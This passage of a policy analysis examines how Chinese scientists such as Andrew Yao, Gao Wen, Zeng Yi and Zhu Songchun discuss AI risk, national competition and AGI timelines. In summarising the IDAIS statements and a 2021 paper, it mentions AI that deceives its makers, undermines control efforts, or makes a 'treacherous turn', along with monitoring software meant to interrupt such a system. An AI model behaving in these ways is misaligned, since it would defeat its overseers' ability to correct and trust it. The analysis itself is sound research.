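### Five joint statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have produced the most detailed requests. Yao and Zhang founded the series in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* is the source for the signatories and meetings with officials up to 2025.

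| Dialogue | What the signatories asked for | Chinese advisers who signed | Reported meeting with Chinese officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Registration of powerful models, outside audits, shutdown of systems that cross red lines, a third of research spending on safety | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng | No |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, deceives its makers, or enables cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Xue | Yes |
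| Venice, September 2024 | International agreements for emergencies, safety guarantees from developers, research on verifying them | Yao, Zeng, Xue | No |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety checks before and after release, red lines that outsiders can verify, systems designed to be safe from the start | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue | Yes |
| London, April 2026 | Testing and, where necessary, delay of models with dangerous cyber abilities; stronger protection against biological misuse | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | No |

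Zhang also took part in Venice, although his name is missing from the organisers' list. Yao is the only Chinese scientist known to have signed all five.

The Oxford text is the most demanding. Its signatories wanted the most advanced developers to convince regulators, during training and before release, that their systems would not cross red lines, and wanted governments to be able to shut down every copy of a system that did, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). In Beijing five months later, they proposed specific red lines. They warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024).

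Earlier warnings had relied on prediction, but at Shanghai the signatories described cases in which existing systems had shown the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Yao had made the same point about deception a month earlier.

The London meeting was mainly about misuse. The signatories expected people with very few resources to gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year, and they thought biological misuse would follow. They treated loss of control only as a later danger that governments should start preparing for. This emphasis probably reflects what had become urgent by 2026 more than a change in their views on loss of control. Yao and Zeng had also signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, so neither was new to the issue of biological misuse.

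One London request was for a binding legal agreement under which models above a certain level of cyber ability would be tested and, if necessary, delayed before wider release. The signatories considered delay especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish such models. By signing, Yao and Zhang supported a measure that could slow developers in their own country, which is stronger evidence of their priorities than a general call for safe AI would be.

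However, a joint statement is a compromise, and a signature does not show how strongly the signatory feels about each request. The organisers also chose whom to invite.

### How close the warnings came to the leadership

IDAIS reports that scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials after the Beijing meeting, and that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". It does not name the officials, and an organiser has an incentive to describe its meetings as successful. The officials may also have been enthusiastic without intending to act on the red lines.

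The Shanghai meeting came closer to China's top leadership. The scientists again presented their statement to unnamed senior officials. On 24 July 2025, while the dialogue was still under way, Shanghai's Party secretary and Politburo member, Chen Jining, met the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and other guests of the World AI Conference, according to TMTPost (2025). Hinton had just signed the statement and speaks mostly about the dangers of AI, so the subject may well have come up. But his meeting with Chen was also a normal courtesy to a Nobel laureate, and it is not evidence that a Chinese scientist pressed Chen to act on those dangers.

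Two signatories at Shanghai, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, worked for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's research institute. The academy's head, Yu Xiaohui, lectured the Politburo on future industries six months later. People inside the state's advisory system had therefore signed a warning about AI that deceives its makers. It is not known whether Yu mentioned the warning in his lecture.

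### Are the warnings meant for foreigners?

There are good reasons to be suspicious of these warnings. Foreign organisations helped to run all five dialogues, and warnings about shared danger support China's claim to a leading role in governing AI. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) study of CnAISDA, the safety association, concludes that the government backs the association mainly to take part in global discussions. Dong (2025), writing from Tsinghua, argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that countries now compete over how to define AI risk. Scientists could be sincere in their warnings and still help the state in that competition.

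The Chinese versions of the warnings are no milder than the English ones, which suggests that the warnings were not only for export. The Chinese version of the Oxford text uses "will" where the English has AI that "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the full London statement in both languages in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The Chinese keeps the binding agreement on delays, the special responsibility of China and the United States, and the reference to loss of control. The oddest difference is in the stakes, which are trillions of dollars and millions of lives in the English but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese, apparently because of careless translation.

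In May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in the American journal *Science*, warning of an "irreversible loss of human control" over autonomous systems. Yao, Zhang and Xue were among the co-authors, and Tsinghua's school of public policy published a full Chinese translation.

University websites have few readers, so the two interviews in People's Daily are stronger evidence. The paper's editors answer to the Party leadership and write for officials and the Chinese public. Xue was blunter there than he had been in front of an American senator. If the objection were right, we would expect him to have been blunter with the senator.

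Xue could have been repeating an approved line in his interview. He spoke within days of Xi's speech to the 2026 World AI Conference, in which Xi called for measures to forestall loss of control, and he praised Xi's "vision and foresight" on AI. But Zeng's interview came out five months before the speech, and Xue had signed the Beijing red lines more than two years before it. Xi's speech therefore cannot have given Xue the idea, though it may have made it easier for him to speak so plainly.

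The objection is more convincing about remedies, because these advisers ask for less at home than abroad, even though they describe the danger in much the same terms. Abroad, Zeng supported a prohibition on superintelligence, but in People's Daily he recommended slowing down a bit. At a meeting near Oxford, Zhang signed a demand that a third of research spending go to safety, but in Shanghai he asked for a tenth. Xue discussed a pause without supporting it.

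### How many scientists agree with them

Nobody appears to have published a survey of Chinese AI researchers' views on frontier risk. The nearest substitute is Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, which questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. Eighty per cent thought that AI would do more good than harm to society, and 7.5 per cent disagreed. The question does not measure fear of catastrophe, because someone may expect AI to be good on balance and still see a real chance of disaster.

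Survey figures from elsewhere cannot be applied to China, but they show how much the results depend on the question asked. Krueger told the Sanders panel that most AI experts put the chance of human extinction, or something equally bad, at 10 per cent or more. Yet Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 per cent of the researchers it surveyed raised existential risk, although a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI.

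The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) found high levels of optimism about AI among both policymakers and the public in China. Xue agrees, and he says the reason is historical, because Europe and America remember the pain of earlier industrial revolutions, whereas new technology was already mature when it reached China.

Among the signatories, Zhang Ya-Qin is only a foreign academician, and Zeng and Xue are not academicians. Gao Wen, Zheng Nanning, Tan Tieniu, Pan Yunhe and Zhang Bo, all full academicians who often advise on AI, are not on the lists for the first four dialogues. Gao's 2024 speech shows that absence from a list does not mean indifference, but Yao is the only full academician among the prominent advisers who has repeatedly warned about loss of control.

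Concern extends beyond this small group. Huang Tiejun, who sat on the education ministry's AI expert group, signed in Beijing, as did the head of the AI company Zhipu and a research director at TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a senior legal scholar who wants the central government to have the power to pause AI systems that pose existential risks. In July 2026 Fudan University published a Chinese-language report on AI ethics that discusses the risks of superintelligence and proposes ethical contracts between people and machines.

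These examples make it unlikely that Yao and Zeng are isolated eccentrics, but don't show what share of Chinese scientists agrees with them. Access to the leadership may matter more than that share in determining what advice leaders hear. At least two people who publicly take the risks of advanced AI seriously have lectured the Politburo, Gao on AI and Xue on other subjects.

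## Public arguments for national competitiveness

Andrew Yao warns about loss of control, but many other academicians talk in public about chips, computing power and China's position against the United States. There is therefore a strong case that elite scientists mainly talk about national competition. The best example is Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018 and directs a large state laboratory. In 2025 he wrote in People's Daily that whoever first achieves strong AI, a common Chinese term for AGI, will dominate future development. Yet in 2021 he had put his name to a paper warning that strong AI could end in catastrophe.

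### Gao Wen's essay in People's Daily

Gao's *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* took up much of page 9 of the newspaper on 24 February 2025. The technology site Laoyaoba reposted the full Chinese text, which is about 5,000 characters long.

Gao first presents the opportunity as a matter of national strength. He calls AI a "strategic high ground in great power competition" and expects the country that leads in it to have more say in world affairs, which will help keep it stable at home. He then turns to industrial growth, better hospitals and schools, and help with climate change and disease. He also repeats a phrase from the State Council's 2017 plan, which called AI a new focus of international competition.

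He places China in the world's first tier, with advantages in policy support, data and the number of places where companies can use AI. He names original theory, computing power and talent as weaknesses. He gives no figures for these, whereas Tan Tieniu's 2018 lecture to the legislature included many unflattering statistics.

Computing power gets the most detailed treatment. Gao considers it as important to production as electricity and water supply. He wants China to build AI data centres faster, fit them with more Chinese equipment and join them into one national network that can send jobs wherever there is spare capacity. The network would extend an existing programme, "East Data, West Computing", which has eight national hubs. He also expects large models to remain the main route to AGI for the foreseeable future, which would make computing power the main thing a country needs to reach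 it.

To make China more self-reliant, Gao calls for a "new type of whole-nation system", in which the state directs laboratories and companies towards shared goals, and for Chinese replacements for foreign AI chips and algorithms. He suggests designs such as chips that users can reconfigure and chips that process data where it is stored. These could suit a country that cannot buy the best chipmaking machines, because their speed is meant to come partly from the chip's layout and not only from smaller parts. But Gao does not want China to cut itself off, and he wants the state to support open models that attract developers from all over the world. He credits DeepSeek's success partly to its decision to release its models openly.

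Safety is the last of Gao's six recommendations and takes up about a twentieth of the essay. He lists concerns about data security, algorithmic discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. He asks for research into how large models work and how to control their risks, and for flexible rules that leave the technology room to develop. He doesn't mention loss of control or the use of AI to make weapons. He mentions strong AI only earlier in the essay, as a prize for whoever develops it first. None of his four quotations from Xi mentions strong AI, so the idea is probably Gao's own.

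### Peng Cheng Laboratory

Gao signed the essay as director of Peng Cheng Laboratory. The governments of Guangdong province and Shenzhen set up the laboratory in 2018 to pool money, scientists and large computers for AI research, according to *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a profile by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Its main facility is a computer called Cloud Brain, which Huawei and Baidu have used to train language models. The second version runs on Huawei processors, according to SHINE's *Huawei, PCL build Cloud Brain II, a new era in AI*. Its first phase could do 100 million billion calculations a second, and the partners planned to increase this tenfold within a year. In 2022 the laboratory and Huawei formed a joint research team, according to MindSpore's *Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei Set Up a Joint Scientific Research Team* (2022).

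The laboratory also does security work. MERICS reports that the laboratory hosts one of China's most sophisticated cyber ranges, a simulated network for practising attack and defence, and that the Chinese military is believed to rehearse offensive operations there.

On 6 January 2025, seven weeks before Gao's essay appeared, the US government put the laboratory on its Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations that it considers a security threat. American suppliers now need a licence to sell the laboratory anything covered by US export rules, and officials refuse applications by default. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) accuses the laboratory and six other Chinese organisations of acquiring or trying to acquire American goods to support military modernisation. It mentions hypersonic weapons but does not specify which of the seven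 worked on them.

Gao's advice fits his laboratory's needs closely. The laboratory runs on Huawei processors and can hardly buy American ones, so it would benefit from better Chinese chips. It also has one of the country's large AI computers, which would make it an obvious candidate for money and a leading role in a national computing network. It has continued to promote the subject, helping to organise a Shanghai forum in July 2026 that presented computing power as "new-generation infrastructure", according to China Daily's *Computing power highlighted as new-generation infrastructure in AI era* (2026).

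Gao held these views before the American sanctions. *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System* (Gao, 2020), a set of slides for a United Nations event, already described the laboratory's task as supplying the AI community with enough computing power, data and open models. The sanctions probably made his case more urgent and more persuasive without changing it much.

### The 2021 paper on the risks of strong AI

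In June 2021, the CAE's journal published a very different text. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets out how strong AI might become dangerous and what researchers could do about it. The last of its seven authors is almost certainly the same Gao Wen, because the journal's English record gives their affiliation as Peking University's computer science department, and Gao's UN slides list that university beside his laboratory. The last name on a Chinese engineering paper is often that of the senior professor, who may have shaped the whole argument or only approved it.

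The paper traces the danger to three sources. The first is that nobody can fully explain how the models work, so nobody can rule out that something has disturbed a system's purpose. The second is that algorithms and hardware fail in situations their designers did not foresee. A European rocket, for example, was lost because a number was too large for its computer. The third is an AI with a will of its own. People might control the first version well, but a system that can redesign itself could improve faster with each redesign, until people no longer understood it.

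Liu and colleagues then explain why ordinary testing might not reveal the problem. They compare people and a strong AI to an employer and a better-informed agent. Such an agent can choose its own strategy, so good behaviour early in development is poor evidence of how it will behave later. They borrow the term "treacherous turn" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the point when an AI becomes capable enough to stop obeying. Yao gave a similar warning about deceptive models four years later.

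The remedies are of uneven quality. Because it is hard to write good values into a system's code, the paper recommends explicit limits on each action the system can take, with separate software that watches its behaviour and interrupts it when necessary. It also reviews four of Bostrom's ideas for giving an AI safe motives:

- write the rules or goals directly
- give the AI modest ambitions
- start from a well-meaning system and make it more capable
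- give it a procedure for working out its own standards

The paper acknowledges that a rule against harming people needs a definition of "harm", and that an AI told to make people smile might stimulate their facial muscles. It also suggests loading human values into the system, but concedes that evolution took a very long time to produce them and that copying the process would be extremely hard.

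Some of the other proposals have little to do with safety, or even work against it. The section on technical standards is partly about making neural networks run faster on chips. The section on making models understandable recommends exploring AI that develops consciousness as people do, although uncontrolled consciousness is one of the three dangers the paper identifies. The paper is a seven-page survey that relies heavily on one Western book and reports no experiments, so its technical contribution is modest.

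But the paper concludes that if AI reaches an "intelligence explosion", in which it rapidly improves itself, the default result will be certain disaster. It proposes that people design a controlled explosion and that countries share their research on strong AI, but it does not conclude that China should stop developing AI. It also criticizes Chinese academics and companies for concentrating on developing AI and paying little attention to making strong AI safe.

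### Why one adviser put his name to both

| Subject | 2021 paper | 2025 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI | Disaster by default if it improves itself without control | Dominance for whoever achieves it first |
| Main risks | Opaque models, unreliable systems, AI that stops obeying | Data security, discrimination, privacy, intellectual property |
| Main safeguards | Limits on actions, monitoring, safe motives | Flexible rules, research on risk control |
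| Other countries | Partners in research on strong AI | Rivals, but also partners on standards, talent and governance |

Gao probably did not change his mind, though that would be the simplest explanation. He spoke about the risks of AGI at the Shanghai conference in July 2024, only seven months before the essay, and is unlikely to have lost interest in the subject so soon.

Gao may also have had little to do with the paper. Huang Tiejun, its sixth author, has written more than Gao on strong AI and later signed the Beijing statement on red lines. One of the positions the paper lists, that the evolution of intelligence cannot be halted, comes from an article by Huang. Still, Gao discussed the same dangers without co-authors in the 2024 speech.

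The most likely explanation is that he believes both and emphasises whichever suits the occasion. The paper's funding supports this. The CAE paid for it through a consulting project on the "security and self-reliance" of new-generation AI, and so treated the two as one subject.

The two texts do differ in how much developers would have to give up. The paper proposes, on privacy grounds, that strong AI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative, which would make the systems much less useful. In the essay, Gao doesn't ask developers to give up anything. Neither text addresses the clearest test of his priorities, which is whether a Chinese laboratory should delay a model that it cannot control.

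### Other academicians

Dai Qionghai, a CAE academician, chairs the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and heads Tsinghua's school of information science. In July 2025 he told a scientific conference in Beijing that AI was a crucial strategic technology, and that China should advance the more mature forms of AI to strengthen its competitive edge, according to *Experts sharpen focus on new frontiers of AI* (Li, 2025). He dismissed fears that AI would replace people, saying that language models could not make decisions by themselves and relied heavily on human input. He also said that the inner workings of deep learning models were hard to explain. This is the first danger in the 2021 paper, but the news report records no warning from him about it.

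Dai's reason for calm, that models could not act alone, quickly became outdated. A year later, experts at the Shanghai conference agreed that AI agents had reached a tipping point, and Global Times (2026) described Chinese AI as moving from "chatting" to "getting things done".

Wu Hequan, who wants people to keep control of AI agents, has also promoted computing power. At an industry conference in August 2025, he called it an invisible but indispensable force behind any change that AI brings, China Daily reported. He is a second adviser who holds both positions, which are compatible because requiring human approval of an agent's decisions does not mean using fewer chips.

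Wang Jian, the CAE academician who founded Alibaba's cloud business, objects to the idea of a race. During the March 2026 session of China's political advisory body, he said people should ask which country's AI contributes more to the world, according to China Daily's *Chinese AI expert urges focus on global impact over AI rivalry* (2026). His language is friendlier than Gao's, but he is still comparing countries, and he expects China to do well on his measure because it releases its models openly.

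Collective events also lean towards national competitiveness. The first "AI academicians' forum", held in Beijing in May 2026, was about new designs for AI chips and included the opening of a chip laboratory. A chip company was among the organisers, according to Huanqiu's *聚焦智能芯片新架构 2026首届人工智能院士论坛在京举办* (2026). In December 2025 China Electronics News, an industry newspaper, printed academicians' advice for the next Five-Year Plan in a special issue for the industry ministry's annual conference. Ouyang Zhongcan, a CAS academician, wrote about display screens and asked for tax and financial support, more research and a self-reliant supply chain.

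These examples show what academicians often talk about, but they make the speakers seem less concerned about frontier risk than they are. Scientists invited to a chip forum will talk about chips because that is the event's topic. Most academicians in computing also built their careers on hardware, networks or computer vision, and would discuss those subjects regardless of their views on loss of control.

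### Falling behind as a security risk

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so a writer can use the same term for the danger of an AI that nobody controls and the danger of depending on American chips. *Security and Development of High-Density Computing Power in China* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), published in the same CAE journal as Gao's paper, lists five challenges for the computers that train large models: insecure supply chains, hardware bottlenecks, incomplete software that depends heavily on others, energy use and cyberattacks. None of these concerns what the models might do, and the first remedy is an industry that China controls itself.

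The argument linking AI safety to national competitiveness has substance. Washington cut off Peng Cheng Laboratory, and a country that runs its hospitals and power grid on foreign AI would be vulnerable to the same treatment. Chinese regulators also cannot inspect or shut down a model on an American company's servers. Safety research needs advanced models too, and defending against AI-assisted cyberattacks may require AI about as capable as the attacker's. A country with weak AI also has little to offer in negotiations over limits, so its rivals have less reason to accept any. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for international security, openly combines the two concerns, arguing that a great power must stay in the first rank of technology and that safety and governance are the key to winning.

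Bengio argues in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* that an AI more intelligent than people could give a few actors an unequalled strategic advantage over everyone else. He wants to reduce that danger for all countries, but an official in Beijing could read his argument as another reason to develop such an AI before other countries do.

The counterargument is that racing weakens control. Chinese chips protect China against an American embargo, but a model trained on Huawei processors is no easier to understand or stop than one trained on Nvidia's. The 2021 paper further weakens Gao's later argument. If early tests reveal little about how a strong AI will behave, developers need time to study it, and a race takes that time away. And if American officials reason as Chinese ones do, each side will treat the other's progress as a threat and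 speed up, making neither safer.

Gao's claim that the first to achieve strong AI will dominate the future assumes that the winner could control the AI it built. If the 2021 paper is right about the default outcome, coming first without solving the control problem would be a disaster for the winner too.

The reply also has a weakness, because China would not prevent a catastrophe by slowing down while American companies continued. It is much more convincing as an argument for limits that both countries accept, and Bengio points out that the pace of AI depends largely on political decisions as well as on science. The idea that development is a form of safety is therefore convincing for supply chains and cyber defence. For loss of control, it justifies research on advanced models but not a rush to build them.

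The competitiveness argument also has no obvious stopping point, since a country that has caught up can still be told to protect its lead. But Singer and Sheehan find that Chinese policy has moved back and forth between growth and control, depending on how leaders saw China's technological and economic position. If that pattern holds, an academician who stresses China's weaknesses may be encouraging looser regulation without ever mentioning it.

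### What an essay in a Party newspaper can show

Gao's essay appeared in a column for studying "Xi Jinping Thought", under a subtitle about deeply comprehending Xi's statements on AI. Essays of this kind follow an approved form. They open by noting the Party's attention to the subject, quote Xi and then explain his policy. In May 2026 Yu Xiaohui, who had lectured the Politburo that January, began an article on AI in the Party journal Qiushi with nearly the same sentences as Gao's essay, including Xi's remark that AI will determine whether China can seize a strategic opportunity.

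Most of the readers are not leaders. Beijing Institute of Technology's *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), a monthly study guide for staff and students, put Gao's essay at the top of its optional reading. The compulsory list consisted mostly of Xi's speeches and activities, including the Politburo session on AI that April. At the university, then, the essay helped pass the leadership's views down to staff and students. Its use there is much weaker evidence that Gao was passing his own views up to the leadership.

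Similar wording does not prove influence either. Two months after Gao named theory and computing power as weaknesses, Xi said at the April session that China still had shortcomings in basic theory and key core technologies. But the 2017 plan had already listed much the same weaknesses, so both men could have been repeating it.

Zhang Ya-Qin's case shows that public essays of this kind can hide much of what a scientist thinks about AI. In July 2025 he signed the Shanghai statement, which warned about AI systems that undermine their makers' efforts to control them. A month later, he and Huo Fupeng, an official of the state's main economic planning agency, published an essay in People's Daily on the government's "AI Plus" programme for spreading AI through the economy (Zhang and Huo, 2025). The essay opens with Xi's call for self-reliance and practical applications, and this opening gives no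 hint that Zhang had just signed such a warning.

Zeng Yi and Xue Lan both discussed loss of control in the newspaper in 2026, so the subject is not forbidden there. But they were answering an interviewer's questions, while Gao was explaining Xi's statements, so his silence on the subject is weak evidence of what he would tell a leader in private. Explaining those statements did not require him to name particular chip designs, compare computing power to electricity or write that the first country to achieve strong AI would dominate. These points are better evidence, and he very likely makes them to officials too.

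## How near and how decisive leading scientists think AGI is

Gao Wen claims that whoever first achieves strong AI will dominate, but China's leaders could also hear from scientists who put AGI about twenty years away, and from others who think today's large language models cannot reach it at all. A leader who believes that AGI is near and will give its owner decisive power would see an American laboratory's project as an emergency. If the leader instead believes that AGI is distant, or will be one useful technology among many, the same project is a commercial challenge and there is time to watch it.

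### Zhu Songchun and "two bombs, one satellite"

Zhu Songchun, a computer vision specialist, has asked the state for more than most other scientists have. According to The Guardian, he moved back to China in August 2020 after 28 years in the United States and joined the national political advisory body in 2023. *AI proposals at Two Sessions* reports that in March 2023 he proposed raising AGI to the level of "two bombs, one satellite", the state programmes that had given China nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite by 1970. Those programmes had priority for money and talent when China was poor, so Zhu was both saying that AGI is important and asking for resources.

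Zhu would be an obvious recipient. He directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which opened in 2020 with backing from the city government and the science ministry. It is the only Chinese laboratory that openly has AGI as its sole mission, according to CSET's *Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*. It has room for 1,000 staff and has recruited about 30 leading scientists educated at American and British universities. CSET reports that Zhu has also made the comparison with the bomb and the satellite directly to high-level state bodies.

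Zhu's idea of AGI is very different from what American companies are building. A large language model learns from an enormous amount of text by practising one simple task, predicting the next word. Zhu instead wants a system that learns many things from few examples, as a child does, an approach he calls "small data, big task". *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) lists his three requirements for such a system. It must handle tasks that nobody defined in advance, set tasks for itself, and act on values instead of just following patterns in data.

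Zhu's main example is Tong Tong, a simulated girl who began with a few toys on a table, then moved to an apartment with a family, a kindergarten and a small town. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* reports that in March 2026 Zhu called Tong Tong the first AGI agent and said that most people in companies who talk about AGI use the word to raise funds. So it is hard to say how near Zhu thinks AGI is. By his definition it has already arrived, but in a form that does household chores in a simulation, which is far from anything that would change the balance of power.

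Zhu has compared China's achievements with language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. A leader who believed this would want to fund BIGAI but would have little reason to fear OpenAI, which also builds language models. Zhu has encouraged this calm. According to CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, he described the AI race in a speech at Peking University as partly a struggle to control the narrative, and complained that some Chinese online media exaggerate America's technological advantages.

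Zhu's proposal seems to have had limited effect. The Politburo called for developing AGI, or "general-purpose AI", soon afterwards, in the spring of 2023, but the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier is a much more likely cause. Two years later, ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic, found no central AGI project on the scale Zhu wanted. Xi had spoken only in general terms about mobilising the country as it did for the bomb and the satellite.

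### Whether Beijing is pursuing AGI

Johnson (2025), a researcher at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that the leadership already agrees with people like Zhu. Johnson traces the goal from the 2017 national plan, which mentions theory for "general artificial intelligence", through Xi's two Politburo sessions on AI to the "AI Plus" programme of August 2025. In between, Beijing founded BIGAI and in 2023 issued measures for "exploring new paths" to AGI, Inner Mongolia and Anhui held AGI competitions, and Shanghai named several branches of AGI for support. Johnson sees spreading AI through the economy and reaching AGI as two parts of one strategy.

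Much of the argument depends on how one translates *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, a system such as a chatbot that does many jobs without matching people at most of them. According to a CSET translator's note, Chinese writers usually mean general-purpose AI. After the Politburo used the term in 2023, a People's Daily article explained it by contrasting general-purpose AI with specialised AI. The industry ministry then included the subject in a funding round whose projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 advanced chips, about a hundredth the size of the largest American clusters planned or built by early 2025.

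The AGI competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui also fit the modest meaning better, because they were contests for applications, with subsidies for winners who settled in Anhui. BIGAI and the parts of Beijing's measures that support brain-inspired systems fit the ambitious meaning. Johnson is therefore right that public bodies in China fund research aimed at AGI, but a city government's funding of one institute does not show what the Politburo believes.

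The national evidence is weaker. Johnson concedes that Xi did not use the term in 2018, but thinks Xi's speech that year presupposed the ambition. Xi did not use it at the April 2025 session either, but Johnson reads that speech as a tacit endorsement. The passages he quotes from the AI Plus programme concern scientific models, software agents and companies built around AI. The programme's numerical targets are 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Because Johnson treats adoption and AGI as parts of the same project, almost any AI policy would count as support for his thesis.

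Other observers of Chinese policy reached the opposite conclusion. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), published two weeks before Johnson's article, contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese companies as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in robots, cars and phones, partly because they are short of chips.

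Johnson's case has since gained some support from the Five-Year Plan adopted in 2026, which ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reads as treating AGI separately from general-purpose large models. If that reading is right, "general-purpose AI" is no longer a natural translation there, because it would make the plan list the same thing twice. But China-US Focus maintains that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, so specialists still disagree about what the words mean.

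The companies' views on AGI have become clearer than the government's. For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen experts and found that certainty that China lacked interest in AGI was weakening. One reason was a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting at which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he was devoted to building AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that AI is now by far the technology China's leaders care about most, but that they see it as a way to improve many industries and have not concluded that AGI is close. This is probably the best summary of the government's position in 2026, and it means a scientist could still persuade the leaders otherwise.

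### Doubts about current methods

Zhang Bo, a CAS academician who helped found AI research in China, has long argued that the field needs a different foundation. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he divides its history into three generations. The first applied rules written by experts, and its programs were rigid and could do little. The second learns from data and is far more capable, but it is fragile, hard to explain and hard to control. Zhang wants a third generation that combines the knowledge of the first with the data, algorithms and computing power of the second.

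In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, Zhang told a conference in Wuzhen that people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines approached human intelligence, but "unexpectedly, we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary." He meant mainly that neural networks behave unreliably, not that they resist human control. His immediate worries were biased algorithms and fraud using fake videos, and he dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to create weapons. He has also warned that machines more intelligent than people would escape control and should face restrictions. Zhang has a commercial interest in some of these concerns because he is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells products for securing AI systems.

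He also thinks there is a trade-off between intelligence and control, because a machine that always obeys cannot show initiative. If so, his third generation may not solve the problem he designed it for, because a system that is easier to explain could still be hard to control once it has the freedom that intelligence requires.

Zhang has partly changed his mind since large language models arrived. He used to oppose his students starting businesses, but in January 2026 he told a meeting of China's leading AI companies that the best students now should, according to a translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). He also said that AI used to be simply a tool, but people now feared it would become a new "subject", an actor in its own right. He said that systems that can act already exist, called systems that can bear responsibility very difficult to achieve,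 and gave no date for conscious systems. He did not withdraw his case for third-generation AI, but he no longer described the existing kind as rudimentary.

Mei Hong, a CAS academician and former president of the China Computer Federation, has criticised expectations of AI more than its methods. He complained, apparently in December 2024, that AI's promoters generalise from isolated successes without regard to the conditions that made them possible, and promise too much (quoted in Fu 2025, *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*). His complaint fairly described much of the industry at the time, and it would remain true of some companies even if AGI were close. It is unclear whether the advances of 2026 have changed his view.

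Fu also cites Tan Tieniu, who repeated his 2018 warning about a rush into AI and said the rush could leave local governments with overcapacity and bad debts. This forecast about investment does not imply that the technology will disappoint, since a technology can change the world even if it ruins many investors, as railways did in the nineteenth century.

Hannas and colleagues compiled the widest collection of doubts. They gathered public statements by senior Chinese scientists, then searched for papers by Chinese researchers that mentioned both general AI and language models. They found 78, discarded 15 as off topic, and identified 24 that address weaknesses of language models. Zheng Qinghua, a CAE academician and president of Tongji University, made one of the fullest complaints. He said the models use too much data and computing power, forget old knowledge when they learn new things, reason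 poorly, and fail to detect their own errors. Zhang Ya-Qin objected that they are inefficient and do not truly understand the physical world. Zeng Yi wanted to imitate the brain's structure.

The collection shows that such doubts were common among prominent scientists, but it doesn't measure how common. An expert chose the 24 papers as examples because they fitted the subject, and several are about improving language models rather than replacing them. Hannas and colleagues also use their findings to argue that Washington should fund alternatives to language models, and that argument is stronger if China has found a promising alternative.

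All these statements predate January 2025, and some are now out of date, most clearly the complaint about weak reasoning. By September 2026, Sheehan mentioned "every big math problem solved" by AI as a kind of news that Americans were used to interpreting. Complaints about cost, memory and knowledge of the physical world have held up better, because a model can prove a theorem and still be expensive to run or bad at physical tasks such as housework.

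Some of the critics have changed their views. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who founded the AI company Zhipu, used to say that making models larger would not by itself guarantee general AI. In January 2026 he still wanted better memory, continuous learning and a combination of the senses, but he thought computers' advantages in storage, programming and search might together produce superintelligence, at least in certain areas. Zhu had not changed his view by March. Andrew Yao expects AGI early and is not one of these sceptics.

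A milder doubt, that AGI will arrive slowly, remains widespread. Zilan Qian, who wrote ChinaTalk's article on self-improvement, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to develop through robots that learn from the physical world, while many Americans expect software to improve itself rapidly inside data centres. The Chinese route would be slower because a robot has to wait for a physical event, such as a cup falling, before it can learn from it. Qian points out that people in each country expect AGI to come from what their country already has, which is factories and robots in China and chips in America. Chinese scientists could therefore be wrong about how quickly AGI will develop because they expect it to depend on robotics, where China is strong.

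### Powerful and dangerous

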